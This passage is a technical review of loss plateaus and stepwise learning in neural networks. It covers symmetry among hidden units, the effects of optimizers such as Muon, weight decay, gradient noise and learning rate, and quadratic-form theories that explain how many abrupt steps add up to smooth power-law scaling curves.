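No study described here measured the symmetry of the units through a plateau and the drop in loss that follows in a transformer trained on real data. Such a study would compare the weights of heads or neurons at successive checkpoints, or test whether a narrower network could reproduce the function computed on the plateau. Existing studies mostly measure the loss, the singular values of whole weight matrices, or the behaviour of selected heads.

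Boix-Adsera and colleagues reported in 2023 that the difference between a transformer's current and starting weights increases in rank during training. They proved this for diagonal weights under certain assumptions, and also saw it in experiments without those assumptions. We would expect the rank to increase step by step if the network were adding effective units, but the rank of a whole matrix does not show whether the heads or neurons were ever alike, silent or dependent on each other.

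In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of the attention weights falls sharply early in language training and then levels off. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, although they seem to conflict, because the earlier one concerns the change in the weights and this one concerns the weights themselves. For example, a matrix with 100 singular values equal to one has a stable rank of 100. If training raises one of them to ten, the stable rank falls to about two, even though the update has added a direction.

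*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) follows the singular values of four language models during training, the largest with two billion parameters. Changes in these values tracked the validation loss. This result links the loss to the weights in realistically designed models, but does not identify which units changed.

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, came closer to measuring relations among weights. They analysed a transformer with one attention head and a tanh feed-forward layer, starting from weights of size ε. When keys and queries are tiny, attention averages over all positions, so early in training the output depends on only three small weight matrices, the value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices. These grow large after a time proportional to 1/ε, as Rawal and DeWeese found for three small layers. Meanwhile, the rows of the value matrix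 turn towards a common line. Later, the key and query matrices begin to change and lose rank.

Chen and Luo prove the alignment under conditions on the signs of the weights, which they checked in experiments. They report both stages in one-layer and multi-layer transformers, on synthetic and real data. Their theoretical model has only one head, so the alignment occurs within that head and is not evidence that several heads behave as one.

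Two other studies looked at individual heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a temporary dip in language models' performance to below chance during training. In a model with 160 million parameters, the share of one selected head's attention that went to the second mention of an item rose from 0.9% at step 2,000, the bottom of the dip, to 85% at step 3,000. A model with 410 million parameters showed a similar jump, from 6% to 72%. These jumps resemble a unit leaving its silent state, but the researchers chose the head for its role in the trained model, low attention to one item does not mean that the head's weights were near zero, and the dip occurred in task performance and was not a plateau in the loss.

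*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) tested the 12 heads in the sixth layer of a transformer with a classifier trained on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Each head was best at recognizing a different subset of tokens. The paper calls this spontaneous symmetry breaking because nothing in the training process assigns particular tokens to particular heads. The experiment shows that the heads divide the work, but heads with random starting weights already differ before training. Linking this division of labour to a plateau would require evidence that the heads had first acted alike or been inactive.

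A transformer's loss can also plateau when each layer has only one attention head, so not every plateau comes from interchangeable heads that have yet to differentiate. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer of this kind, trained to rearrange a sequence of numbers according to a given permutation. During the plateau, the model learned to output the right numbers in the wrong order, and its internal representations of different positions became similar.

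### Recurrent networks and other ways of learning

Stage-like learning also occurs in networks and training methods that the theory does not cover. In a recurrent network, hidden units send signals to one another from one step to the next. The units are interchangeable, but exchanging two of them means exchanging both their incoming and outgoing connections within the same weight matrix. The layer is not a sum of terms with separate weights, so the proofs for embedded fixed points do not apply directly. Gradient flow still preserves states in which exchanging two units leaves all the weights unchanged, because this follows from the symmetry alone.

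Self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from data without labels, is closer to the original theory because it often uses ordinary feed-forward networks and a fixed loss function. Simon and colleagues reported in 2023 that the loss can fall in steps, with the network learning one dimension of its internal representation at each step. This resembles how rank grows in linear networks. Zhang and colleagues also mention stages in predictive coding, a learning method in which the layers adjust their activity to reduce local prediction errors before the weights change.

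Plateaus in reinforcement learning are harder to explain by saddles. An agent's actions determine which data it sees next, so the loss function and its saddles change as the agent learns. Schaul and colleagues (2019) attributed the plateaus to this feedback. As an agent improves at one part of a task, it collects more data about that part and less about the others, which can force it to learn the parts one at a time. Their explanation does not depend on interchangeable hidden units, although the agents' networks have them.

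## What lengthens, shortens or removes plateaus

The network's architecture produces interchangeable units, embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds. The last two premises of the argument concern how unevenly the weights grow and how close they start to a state of reduced effective width, and these depend on the data, the random starting weights and the optimizer. Experimenters can vary all three and check whether the plateaus change as the theory predicts.

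### Two conditions

Zhang and colleagues restate the two premises as conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics:

1. The path by which the weights leave a saddle closely follows an invariant manifold with only a few more effective units.
2. Training starts near an invariant manifold with fewer effective units than the network needs to reach zero loss.

Tanh networks generally do not meet the first condition, because tanh units that point in the same direction do not act as one unit. Large random starting weights do not meet the second condition, because they almost surely lie far from every such manifold. The second condition also fails if a single unit can compute everything the architecture can. This is true of linear networks with a single input or a single output, and of linear attention with merged keys and queries, so these models have at most one plateau.

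Both conditions concern a sequence of saddles, and a single plateau can occur without them. For example, Saad and Solla's student network starts with weights of ordinary size, and its units become alike only during early training. The conditions are also not yet quantitative. Zhang and colleagues leave open how close the weights must be to a manifold to reach the saddle on it before drifting away. Knowing this distance could allow rigorous proofs for more architectures.

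### Number of units and strength of the directions

Zhang and colleagues compared a linear network with a linear attention model on tasks with three directions to learn. The strengths of the directions followed a power law, sₙ = n^(−κ) for n = 1, 2, 3, rescaled to sum to one. These strengths were the singular values of the input-output correlation matrix in the linear network and the positive eigenvalues of the corresponding matrix in the attention model.

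Adding units to the linear network hardly changed its loss curve, as long as there were enough units for all three directions. The theory predicts this because the growth rates depend on the data and are the same for all units. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, because the largest random starting sizes are then closer together.

The growth law dv/dt = v² gives a rough estimate of this effect. If ten units have Gaussian starting values with a standard deviation of 0.005, the two largest are typically about 0.0077 and 0.0050, so those units take off at about t = 130 and t = 200. With 100 units, the two largest are about 0.0125 and 0.0107, and those units take off at about t = 80 and t = 93. The first wait is about 40% shorter, and the gap between the two takeoffs shrinks by about 80%, from 70 to 13.

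Changing κ tests the role of the data. In a linear network with whitened inputs, direction k becomes large at about time ln(1/ε)/sₖ. The table gives these times in units of ln(1/ε).

| κ | Strengths | First direction | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

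Lowering κ makes the network learn the three directions closer together in time, until it learns them all at once. Lowering κ also lengthens the first plateau, because the strengths always add up to one.

In the simulations, lowering κ shortened the plateaus in both models. At κ = 0, the linear network had only its first plateau, after which its effective width jumped from zero to three. The attention model, which had 25 heads, still showed several plateaus at κ = 0.

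### Where training starts

The second condition requires a start near an invariant manifold, but not near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues tested this in linear networks by starting from large low-rank weights with a small random perturbation, which are far from zero but close to a manifold of low effective width. The loss first fell exponentially, then went through plateaus, each followed by an S-shaped drop. To their knowledge, nobody had observed this pattern before.

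In the earlier example with singular values 2 and 1, suppose the first direction starts at strength one and the second at one millionth. The first direction reaches 90% of its final strength at t = 0.55, but the second does not reach 10% until t = 5.8. The loss therefore starts falling immediately, then stays near 0.5 for about five units of time. When both directions start at one millionth instead, the plateau lasts 1.6 units.

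If the low-rank starting weights already have as many effective units as the target needs, the loss falls exponentially with no plateau, and the network still ends with low-rank weights adapted to the task. This experiment shows that a smooth exponential loss curve is not a reliable sign of the kernel regime, in which the network hardly learns features of its own, though researchers often treat it as one.

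With ordinary Gaussian starting weights, increasing the initialization scale gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate scales, the weights passed farther from the saddles, and the plateaus were faint. The network still learned functions of approximately increasing complexity, so a loss curve without clear steps does not rule out learning in stages. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that, in architectures with saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the distance between the starting weights and the manifolds of low effective width determines how strongly a network learns features.

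### Small and spread-out inputs

Practitioners rarely report plateaus, although plateaus should be common if they follow from the general structure of neural networks. Yoshida and Okada (2019), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, examined whether the data explain this. Small ReLU networks showed plateaus when trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, but not when trained on MNIST digits. When Yoshida and Okada trained the same two-unit student network with inputs from Iris, from MNIST and from a Gaussian distribution, the loss curves also differed greatly.

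Saad and Solla assumed independent inputs with a variance of one. Yoshida and Okada allowed any covariance matrix Σ, so the overlaps become Qᵢₖ = uᵢᵀΣuₖ and Rᵢₙ = uᵢᵀΣBₙ. Each training step moves the weights along the input x, and averaging over inputs introduces another factor of Σ. The change in uᵢᵀΣuₖ therefore depends on uᵢᵀΣ²uₖ, whose change depends on uᵢᵀΣ³uₖ, and so on. If Σ has d different eigenvalues, its d-th power is a linear combination of lower powers, so the chain ends. The resulting finite set of equations depends on Σ only through the distribution of its eigenvalues, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions.

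Yoshida and Okada solved the equations numerically for two student units and two teacher units. When all eigenvalues had the same value μ, lowering μ made the plateau lower and much longer. The plateau's length grew faster than 1/μ, the factor by which a linear network would slow down.

Saad and Solla's fixed-point calculation explains this for small learning rates. If the teacher vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the error on the plateau is

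E = (2/π)[arcsin p − 2 arcsin(p/2)], where p = μ/(1 + μ),

and the difference between the student units grows at the rate

λ = (2ημ³/π) / [√(4 + 2μ) · (1 + 3μ/2)^(3/2)].

For small μ, this rate is proportional to μ³. The table gives the values of both formulas at μ = 1 and at the average eigenvalues that Yoshida and Okada report for the two datasets.

| μ | Plateau error, as a share of the error of a student that outputs zero | Time constant 1/λ |
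|---|---|---|
| 15.9 (Iris) | 20% | 0.29/η |
| 1 | 3.5% | 15/η |
| 0.112 (MNIST) | 0.13% | 2,900/η |

Small inputs keep the units in the nearly linear part of their activation function, where one unit can reproduce the combined output of two almost perfectly. Only the function's slight curvature distinguishes two units from one, so the remaining error is tiny and the signal that separates the units is very weak.

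The numbers for Iris and MNIST are only illustrative, since real datasets have unequal eigenvalues. Yoshida and Okada studied the effect of unequal eigenvalues by setting half of them to 1 − Δ/2 and the other half to 1 + Δ/2. A larger Δ shortened the plateau even though the average variance stayed the same, probably because differences between the units grow faster along input directions with high variance.

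Small and spread-out eigenvalues therefore make plateaus hard to notice. Yoshida and Okada suggest that networks trained on MNIST may be on a plateau too long and too low to see. Their criterion for a plateau uses the logarithm of the loss, so it can detect one at a thousandth of the initial error, which would be invisible on an ordinary plot.

Data cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found two clear plateaus on pairs of MNIST digits when they started from weights of about one millionth. Practitioners usually start from much larger random weights. Many of their networks also have skip connections, which shorten plateaus, and several outputs, which have a similar effect according to earlier work cited by Yoshida and Okada.

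### Muon and the loss of sequential learning

The choice of optimizer can also shorten plateaus. Natural gradient descent does so by amplifying the weak gradient that separates similar units. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value of a weight matrix's gradient with one, so its steps are equally large in all the corresponding singular directions.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses a simplified version of this rule, spectral gradient descent, which uses no momentum and computes the decomposition exactly. In a linear network with whitened inputs and aligned weights, the incoming and outgoing weights for each direction then grow at speed one until their product reaches the singular value sₖ. At time t, the strength of direction k is

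aₖ(t) = min(t², sₖ),

so the network finishes learning it at t = √sₖ. The paper credits Vasudeva and colleagues with this result. With singular values 2 and 1, the weaker direction is complete at t = 1 and the stronger one at t = 1.41, which reverses the order under gradient flow.

The loss function and its saddles are unchanged, but the weights do not stay near the saddles for long, because the spectral update has the same size however small the gradient is. The starting size ε therefore has almost no effect on the timing.

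Linear attention behaves similarly. If there is one head per input direction and the sequences are long, the head for a direction with variance λ takes time proportional to λ^(−1/3). A direction with variance 0.1 takes 1.6 times as long as one with variance 0.4, compared with 16 times as long under gradient flow.

The drawback of constant-size steps is that they stay the same size after the network has learned a direction, when the gradient along it is mostly noise. In simulations of linear networks, the learned singular values oscillated around their correct values, and momentum did not stop this.

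#### What sequential learning contributes

The same paper reports three experiments that test for drawbacks of learning everything at once. In the first, a convolutional network learned to classify MNIST digits, and each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, which began to use the pixel earlier. At the end of the main runs, the SGD-trained network depended more on the digit and the Muon-trained network more on the pixel.

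The brightness of the pixel determined which optimizer did better on images without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because the pixel was then the dominant feature and SGD learned it first. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps only if that feature is the one the network should learn.

The second experiment tested whether a linear network would learn a structure shared by several tasks. The network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, connected through one shared hidden layer. It had to map four numbers to four vectors, and the mapping was the same for every source and destination, although each source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs. The network trained with SGD gave correct outputs for all 49, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent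 fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly but failed on the others.

The difference comes from learning speed. Under gradient descent, a representation that serves many combinations receives a gradient from each of them, so it grows faster than separate solutions for individual combinations. The spectral update removes this advantage. After training with SGD, the hidden layer had a rank of about four, the dimension of the task, while spectral gradient descent produced a much higher rank.

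The third experiment trained a two-layer transformer, with softmax attention and two heads per layer, to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. It was then tested on steps of −2, which it had never seen. The model trained with SGD did almost as well on this step as on the step of 2, but the model trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD model's solution was concentrated in one dominant head, while the Muon model used both heads about equally.

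These small tasks were designed to expose a weakness, and each took only minutes on a single graphics processor. The experiments show that the order of learning can affect what a network generalizes to, but they do not show that Muon harms large language models. Other researchers have found that Muon does better than other optimizers when some kinds of example are rare, because it learns them alongside the common ones.

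### Weight decay

Hidden units usually become more different from one another during training, but some common training methods push them back together. One is weight decay, which favours small weights by adding a penalty of (γ/2)|θ|² to the loss. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* proves that strong enough weight decay favours states in which interchangeable units are identical.

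With two units, replacing both θ₁ and θ₂ by their average lowers the penalty by (γ/4)|θ₁ − θ₂|², whatever the data. This may worsen the fit to the data, but for any given pair of units, the average gives a lower total loss once γ is large enough.

The effect on plateaus is easy to calculate for a linear network with aligned weights. The equation for the strength of a direction becomes

da/dt = 2a(s − γ − a),

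so weight decay acts as if it reduced every singular value by γ. With singular values 2 and 1 and γ = ½, the time between learning the first direction and the second grows from 0.5 ln(1/ε) to 1.33 ln(1/ε). If γ lies between 1 and 2, the second direction never grows, and the network stays at effective width one permanently.

More generally, let −c be the most negative curvature of the data loss in the directions that make the units differ. Gradient descent leaves the symmetric state if γ is smaller than c and returns to it if γ is larger.

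The paper tested this in ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. With weight decay, neurons in the second-to-last layer formed groups with strongly correlated activity, but such groups were rare without it. This shows that units can become alike in a realistic network, but the result describes the end of training, not a plateau.

### Gradient noise

The noise of stochastic gradient descent can hold the weights in a symmetric state. Two identical units receive the same gradient from every batch of examples, so the noise cannot separate them. If the units differ slightly, the effect of the noise is proportional to the difference δ between them.

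Near the symmetric state, each step multiplies the difference δ by 1 − η(ξ + γ), where ξ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. The difference disappears in the long run if the average of ln|1 − η(ξ + γ)| is negative.

For example, suppose there is no weight decay and ξ is 1 on half the batches and −1.2 on the others. The average curvature is −0.1, so gradient descent on the full dataset would leave the symmetric state. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two kinds of batch multiply δ by 0.5 and 1.6. One batch of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, so the units become more alike. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 1.12, and their product is 1.008, so the units slowly separate. The threshold is a learning rate of about 0.17.

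The effect depends on noise that vanishes when the units are equal. Adding independent noise to each weight's gradient instead separates identical units, and *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* recommends it for networks that have lost the ability to learn new tasks.

### Large learning rates

*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* derives a limit on how quickly units can separate or merge. Let d be the distance between the weights of units i and j, and let K be the largest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change. Exchanging the two units moves the full set of weights by √2·d, so the gradient changes by at most √2·K·d. By permutation symmetry, the exchange merely swaps the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ of the two units, which is a change of √2·|gᵢ − gⱼ|. Therefore |gᵢ − gⱼ| ≤ Kd, and after one step of gradient descent the new distance d′ satisfies

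(1 − ηK)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK)d.

The upper limit implies a minimum length for any plateau that ends when similar units separate. If two units differ by one millionth and ηK = 0.1, they need at least ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1) ≈ 145 steps to differ by one.

If ηK is less than one, the lower limit means that d′ cannot be zero unless d is zero, so different units never become equal. With a larger learning rate they can merge, and the upper limit then prevents them from separating again, so the effective width can shrink permanently.

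Near the current weights, K is approximately the largest curvature of the loss. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent often raises this curvature to about 2/η, a state known as the edge of stability. There ηK is about 2, which is above the threshold for merging. The paper therefore suggests that the network trains in two phases, first learning the task while its units stay distinct and later becoming simpler as units merge.

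Higher learning rates shorten the plateau in Saad and Solla's model because the units separate faster, but they also strengthen the noise and make merging possible.

This theory has been tested only in small experiments. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learned to classify MNIST digits, starting from weights on the surface of a sphere. During training, the researchers counted the connected pieces, loops and cavities in the shape formed by the units. The counts stayed the same with a small learning rate and changed with a large one, and the network learned the task in both cases. The changed counts show that the arrangement of the units changed, but they do not identify which units merged or whether the loss was on a plateau at the time.

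## How many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

After the first moments of training, the loss of a large language model usually falls without plateaus and follows a power law. After t steps it is approximately ct^(−α) + E, where c, α and E are constants. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and similar formulas describe how the final loss falls with more data or a larger model. Sudden learning can produce a smooth curve like this if the network learns a great many things, each abruptly but at a different time.

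### Steps inside the loss of language models

The loss of a language model is an average over tokens, the words and word fragments that it predicts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss of individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. Typically, a token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped within a short interval and then levelled off. The same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time.

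The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late, so Wang and colleagues replaced each one with a copy of the average shape at the same learning time and added up the copies. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the sum closely matched how fast the total loss fell. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model. The power law comes mainly from the distribution of learning times, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. When they gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen period, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

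Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* by splitting changes in the loss along different directions in weight space. In models trained on arithmetic and on English text, they found groups of related examples with breakthroughs that are not visible in the total loss.

Both studies measured what models predict and did not look at the hidden units, so they do not show that a model's effective width grows at each step hidden within the smooth curve. Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve with a single drop to every token, which captures the main drop and ignores smaller ones.

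### One quadratic form for many architectures

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derive both the steps and the power law from one set of equations. They are the team that had proposed in 2025 that parameter symmetries organize learning in stages. Their starting point is a layer of H interchangeable units whose weights are all close to zero. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the weight vectors θ₁, …, θ_H, each containing a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The theorem has three conditions:

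- Exchanging two units does not change the output.
- The output is a smooth function of the weights, with three continuous derivatives.
- A unit whose weights are all zero receives no gradient, whatever the weights of the other units.

Near zero, the output for an input x is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + Tr[WWᵀA(x)] + terms of third and higher order,

where f₀ is the output at zero weights and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The middle term is the same as Σᵢ θᵢᵀA(x)θᵢ, one contribution per unit. The architecture enters only through the symmetric matrix A(x), which Ziyin and colleagues call the structure matrix.

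The proof expands f in powers of the weights. The first-order terms contain the gradient at zero, which vanishes by the third condition. A second-order term that pairs unit i with a different unit j measures how the gradient of unit i changes with the weights of unit j. When the weights of unit i are zero, that gradient is zero for any weights of unit j, so these terms vanish too. The remaining second-order terms pair each unit with itself, and by permutation symmetry they have the same matrix A(x) for every unit.

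#### Hidden neurons

Consider hidden neurons that contribute v φ(u·x), with φ(0) = 0. For small weights, φ(u·x) is approximately φ′(0) u·x, so each neuron contributes φ′(0) v(u·x). With θ = (u, v), the structure matrix is

A(x) = ½ φ′(0) · [[0, x], [xᵀ, 0]].

The zero blocks mean that incoming weights do not multiply each other at this order, and neither do outgoing weights. The entries x couple incoming weights to outgoing weights. For tanh, where φ′(0) = 1, this is a linear network, which agrees with the expansion Zhang and colleagues used.

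Here, "quadratic" refers to the degree in the incoming and outgoing weights together. A unit of the form v(u·x)², which earlier sections called quadratic, is cubic in this sense, and its structure matrix is zero. The theorem still holds for such a network but gives no information about how it learns.

#### Attention heads

A softmax attention head passes a weighted average of its input tokens through a value matrix V and a readout vector v. When the query and key weights are tiny, as in Chen and Luo's transformer, this is a plain average, x_avg, and the head contributes vᵀV x_avg. This is already a product of two small weights, v and V.

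The head favours some tokens over others through the product of a query weight and a key weight. That product is multiplied by v and V before it reaches the output, so its contribution is fourth order in the weights. If all weights are about 0.01, the plain average contributes terms of order 10⁻⁴, and the queries and keys contribute terms of order 10⁻⁸. The queries and keys therefore drop out of A(x), and the head at first acts like a linear network applied to the average token.

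The result depends on softmax and on training the values. If v and V are fixed, the product of queries and keys becomes the leading term, and A(x) couples those two instead. Without softmax there is no plain average, and the leading term is a product of three or more weights, so this theory does not cover the staircase that Zhang, Singh and colleagues found in linear attention.

Ziyin and colleagues also compute A(x) for convolutional layers and for mixtures of experts, which combine several subnetworks. They list 17 models that reduce exactly or approximately to the quadratic form, including diagonal linear networks.

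### Modes that compete like species

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves a model whose output depends on the weights only through M = WWᵀ. For the squared loss ⟨(f − y)²⟩, gradient flow gives

dW/dt = −HW, with H = 4⟨(f(x) − y)A(x)⟩,

and therefore

dM/dt = −(HM + MH).

Since f depends only on M, so does H. The equation for M is therefore closed, so one can follow training without knowing the individual weights. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum and weight decay.

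M has one row and one column for each weight of a single neuron, so its size does not depend on the width of the layer. With 20 inputs and one output, each neuron has 21 weights and M has 231 distinct entries. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a much narrower quadratic form can reproduce the training of a wide one step by step, after suitable rescaling. In this example, 22 neurons are enough. The proof covers only the quadratic form. The original network also has higher-order terms, which matter once the weights have grown.

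The equation for M has no general solution. It simplifies if the matrices A(x) of all training examples commute, which means that the order in which one multiplies them does not matter. They then share a set of eigenvectors. Let λₖ(x) be the eigenvalue of A(x) for the k-th of these, and let zₖ ≥ 0 be the size of M along it. Each zₖ is a "mode" and obeys

dzₖ/dt = zₖ(rₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼzⱼ), with rₖ = 8⟨yλₖ⟩ and Cₖⱼ = 8⟨λₖλⱼ⟩.

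This is the Lotka–Volterra equation from ecology, which also appears in Berthier's diagonal networks, with rₖ as the growth rate of mode k. If Cₖⱼ is positive, modes k and j compete for the same part of the target, and if it is negative, they help each other grow.

Diagonal networks always meet the commuting condition because their structure matrices are diagonal, but ordinary networks rarely meet it. Multiplying out the matrices for hidden neurons with one output shows that A(x) and A(x′) commute only if x and x′ lie on the same line through the origin. For linear networks with several outputs, Ziyin and colleagues recover the solution of Saxe and colleagues by assuming aligned starting weights rather than the commuting condition.

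### Activation times

Suppose that modes do not interact, so Cₖⱼ = 0 for different k and j. Each mode then follows dz/dt = z(r − Cz), the same kind of S-shaped curve as a direction in a linear network, and ends at z = r/C. From a small starting size ε it grows as ε exp(rt) until it is of order one, so the activation time is

t* ≈ (1/ζ) ln(1/ε).

Here the growth rate ζ equals r. M contains products of two weights, so starting weights of about 0.01 correspond to ε = 10⁻⁴.

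The table gives an example with ε = 10⁻⁴ and three modes that all have a final size of one.

| Growth rate ζ | 10% of final size | Activation time (50%) | 90% of final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 1/2 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 22.8 |
| 1/4 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |

The network learns each mode almost completely before the next becomes noticeable, so the loss has a plateau before each drop. As in linear networks, smaller starting weights make the plateaus last longer but not the drops, so the drops become perfectly sharp, relative to the time between them, only in the limit as the starting weights go to zero. For any fixed starting scale ε, the loss is a smooth function of time.

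Ziyin and colleagues checked these formulas with five modes, whose rates were 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and with ε = 10⁻⁵. All five modes had C = 1 and therefore different final sizes, so the researchers used the more precise formula ln(r/(Cε))/r. It predicts activation at times 11.5, 21.6, 40.5, 75.5 and 140. In the simulation, the loss dropped at these times and was flat in between.

### Adding up the steps

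When mode k activates, the loss falls by a fixed amount Vₖ, the mode's strength. Suppose that there are infinitely many modes and that both quantities follow power laws:

Vₖ ∝ k^(−α₁) and ζₖ ∝ k^(−α₂), with α₁ > 1 and α₂ > 0.

The condition on α₁ keeps the total loss finite. It is convenient to measure time in units of ln(1/ε), as τ = t/ln(1/ε). For very small ε, mode k is then complete if τ > 1/ζₖ and has not started if τ < 1/ζₖ. Since 1/ζₖ grows as k^α₂, the network has learned approximately the first K modes at time τ, where

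K ∝ τ^(1/α₂).

The remaining loss is the sum of the strengths of all later modes, which is close to an integral:

Σ_{k>K} k^(−α₁) ≈ K^(−(α₁−1))/(α₁ − 1).

Substituting K gives a loss that falls in proportion to

τ^(−(α₁−1)/α₂).

For example, if α₁ = 2, α₂ = 0.8 and both constants of proportionality equal one, the exponent is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Time τ | Modes learned | Remaining loss | Share of it that the next mode removes |
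|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 0.057 | 5% |
| 100 | 316 | 0.0032 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 5,623 | 0.00018 | 0.02% |

Every tenfold increase in time lowers the loss by a factor of about 18. The steps are perfectly sharp in this calculation, but they soon become too small to see on a plot.

With realistic starting weights, the steps also overlap. In the example, activation times grow as k^0.8, so the time between two successive activations is about 0.8/k of the elapsed time. A mode takes 4.4/ln(1/ε) of the elapsed time to rise from 10% to 90%. For ε = 10⁻⁴ this is about half, so modes overlap from the second one on. Keeping the first 100 steps separate would require ε of about 10⁻²³⁸. Smaller starting weights therefore make only a few more steps visible at the beginning of the curve.

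The same argument applies to single examples. If the structure matrices of different examples multiply to zero, the network learns each example independently, at its own time. When the targets yᵤ fall as µ^(−γ₁) over examples µ = 1, 2, … and the growth rates fall as µ^(−γ₂), the exponent is (2γ₁ − 1)/γ₂. The factor of two appears because each unlearned example contributes its squared target to the loss.

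Ziyin and colleagues limit their claim to the loss during a single training run. They do not derive how the final loss depends on model size or the amount of data.

### Tests of the quadratic form

The most direct test is to train a network and its quadratic form from the same starting weights. Ziyin and colleagues did this for a tanh network, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer, each with gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The targets had four directions of strength 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. When the starting weights had a typical size of 0.01, the network and its quadratic form learned the four directions at almost exactly the same times. At 0.2, their curves visibly separated.

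The size of the signals explains the difference in the tanh network. The network had 20 inputs, so if each has variance one, the sum u·x entering a neuron is typically 0.2 · √20 ≈ 0.9 at the larger scale. The tanh of 0.9 is 0.72, so the neuron is far from linear. At the smaller scale, the sum is about 0.045, and tanh changes it by less than 0.1%, so the neuron is nearly linear.

A network that starts with small weights can still diverge from its quadratic form later in training, because the weights grow. In the tests above, a quadratic form generated the targets, so the student's quadratic form could fit them. When the target was a tanh network with large weights, a student with starting weights of 0.001 followed its quadratic form for the first 100 of 2,000 steps and then diverged from it. On a simple task with real images, telling odd from even MNIST digits, the network and its quadratic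 form were indistinguishable throughout training.

#### A network built to have a power law

To test the exponent, Ziyin and colleagues built a tanh network with 64 hidden units, each of which reads a single wave of the input. Unit k receives k^(−θ) · √2 cos(2πkx), and the target is a sum of the same waves with coefficients k^(−β). The waves do not interact, so each one is a separate mode. The growth rate is proportional to the product of the wave's size and its coefficient in the target, k^(−(θ+β)). The strength is the squared coefficient, k^(−2β). The predicted exponent is therefore

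(2β − 1)/(θ + β).

With β = 1.5, the predicted exponents are 1.33, 1 and 0.8 for θ = 0, 0.5 and 1. The measured losses followed these power laws but fell slightly more steeply. Ziyin and colleagues show that this deviation comes from the finite size of the starting weights, which makes weak modes activate somewhat earlier than the formula for vanishing ε predicts. For θ = 0 and their starting weights of 10⁻⁴, their correction raises the exponent from 1.33 to about 1.4.

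An ordinary tanh network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same target from the raw number x, did not follow a power law. The theory does not predict one here, because with one input and one output the network's quadratic form has a single growing mode, so there are no separate steps to add up.

The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about layers of interchangeable units, because each unit in the wave network has its own frequency, so exchanging the weights of two units would change the function.

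#### Where the theory stops

The main assumption behind the exponent is that growth rates and strengths follow power laws. Ziyin and colleagues state that their theory does not predict this, and that it is an open question whether realistic data and architectures produce such a spectrum. Wang and colleagues found that the learning times of tokens in real text approximately follow a power law, which is encouraging, but nobody has traced those times to the growth rates of modes in M.

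Ziyin and colleagues also saw plateaus in their experiments that the quadratic form does not explain, and they attribute these to cubic and higher terms. Such terms can cause plateaus, since networks of units like v(u·x)² have plateaus but no quadratic term. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero. Biases and normalization layers need separate treatment. The theorem about training does not cover Adam, although the quadratic form tracked training with Adam accurately in the experiments.

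The steps may also differ in shape from those in language models. In the quadratic form, a mode that activates four times later takes four times as long to rise. Wang and colleagues found that their token curves had similar shapes when aligned by shifting them in time, without stretching the later ones.

### Many teacher units

The summation does not depend on the quadratic form. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a power law for a network whose leading terms are of much higher order. The teacher network has P hidden units with perpendicular weight vectors, and unit p has the outgoing weight p^(−β), with β > ½. The student trains on each Gaussian input once and starts from tiny weights. The activation is an even function whose Hermite expansion, the polynomial series used earlier for wide networks, has no terms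 of degree one to three.

Such an activation gives almost no signal until a student unit points roughly towards a teacher unit. Ren and colleagues prove that the student recovers teacher unit p abruptly, at a time proportional to p^β. Shortly before that time the matching student unit is still tiny and barely aligned, and shortly afterwards it has the right direction and size. The loss follows the power law

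t^(−(2β−1)/β).

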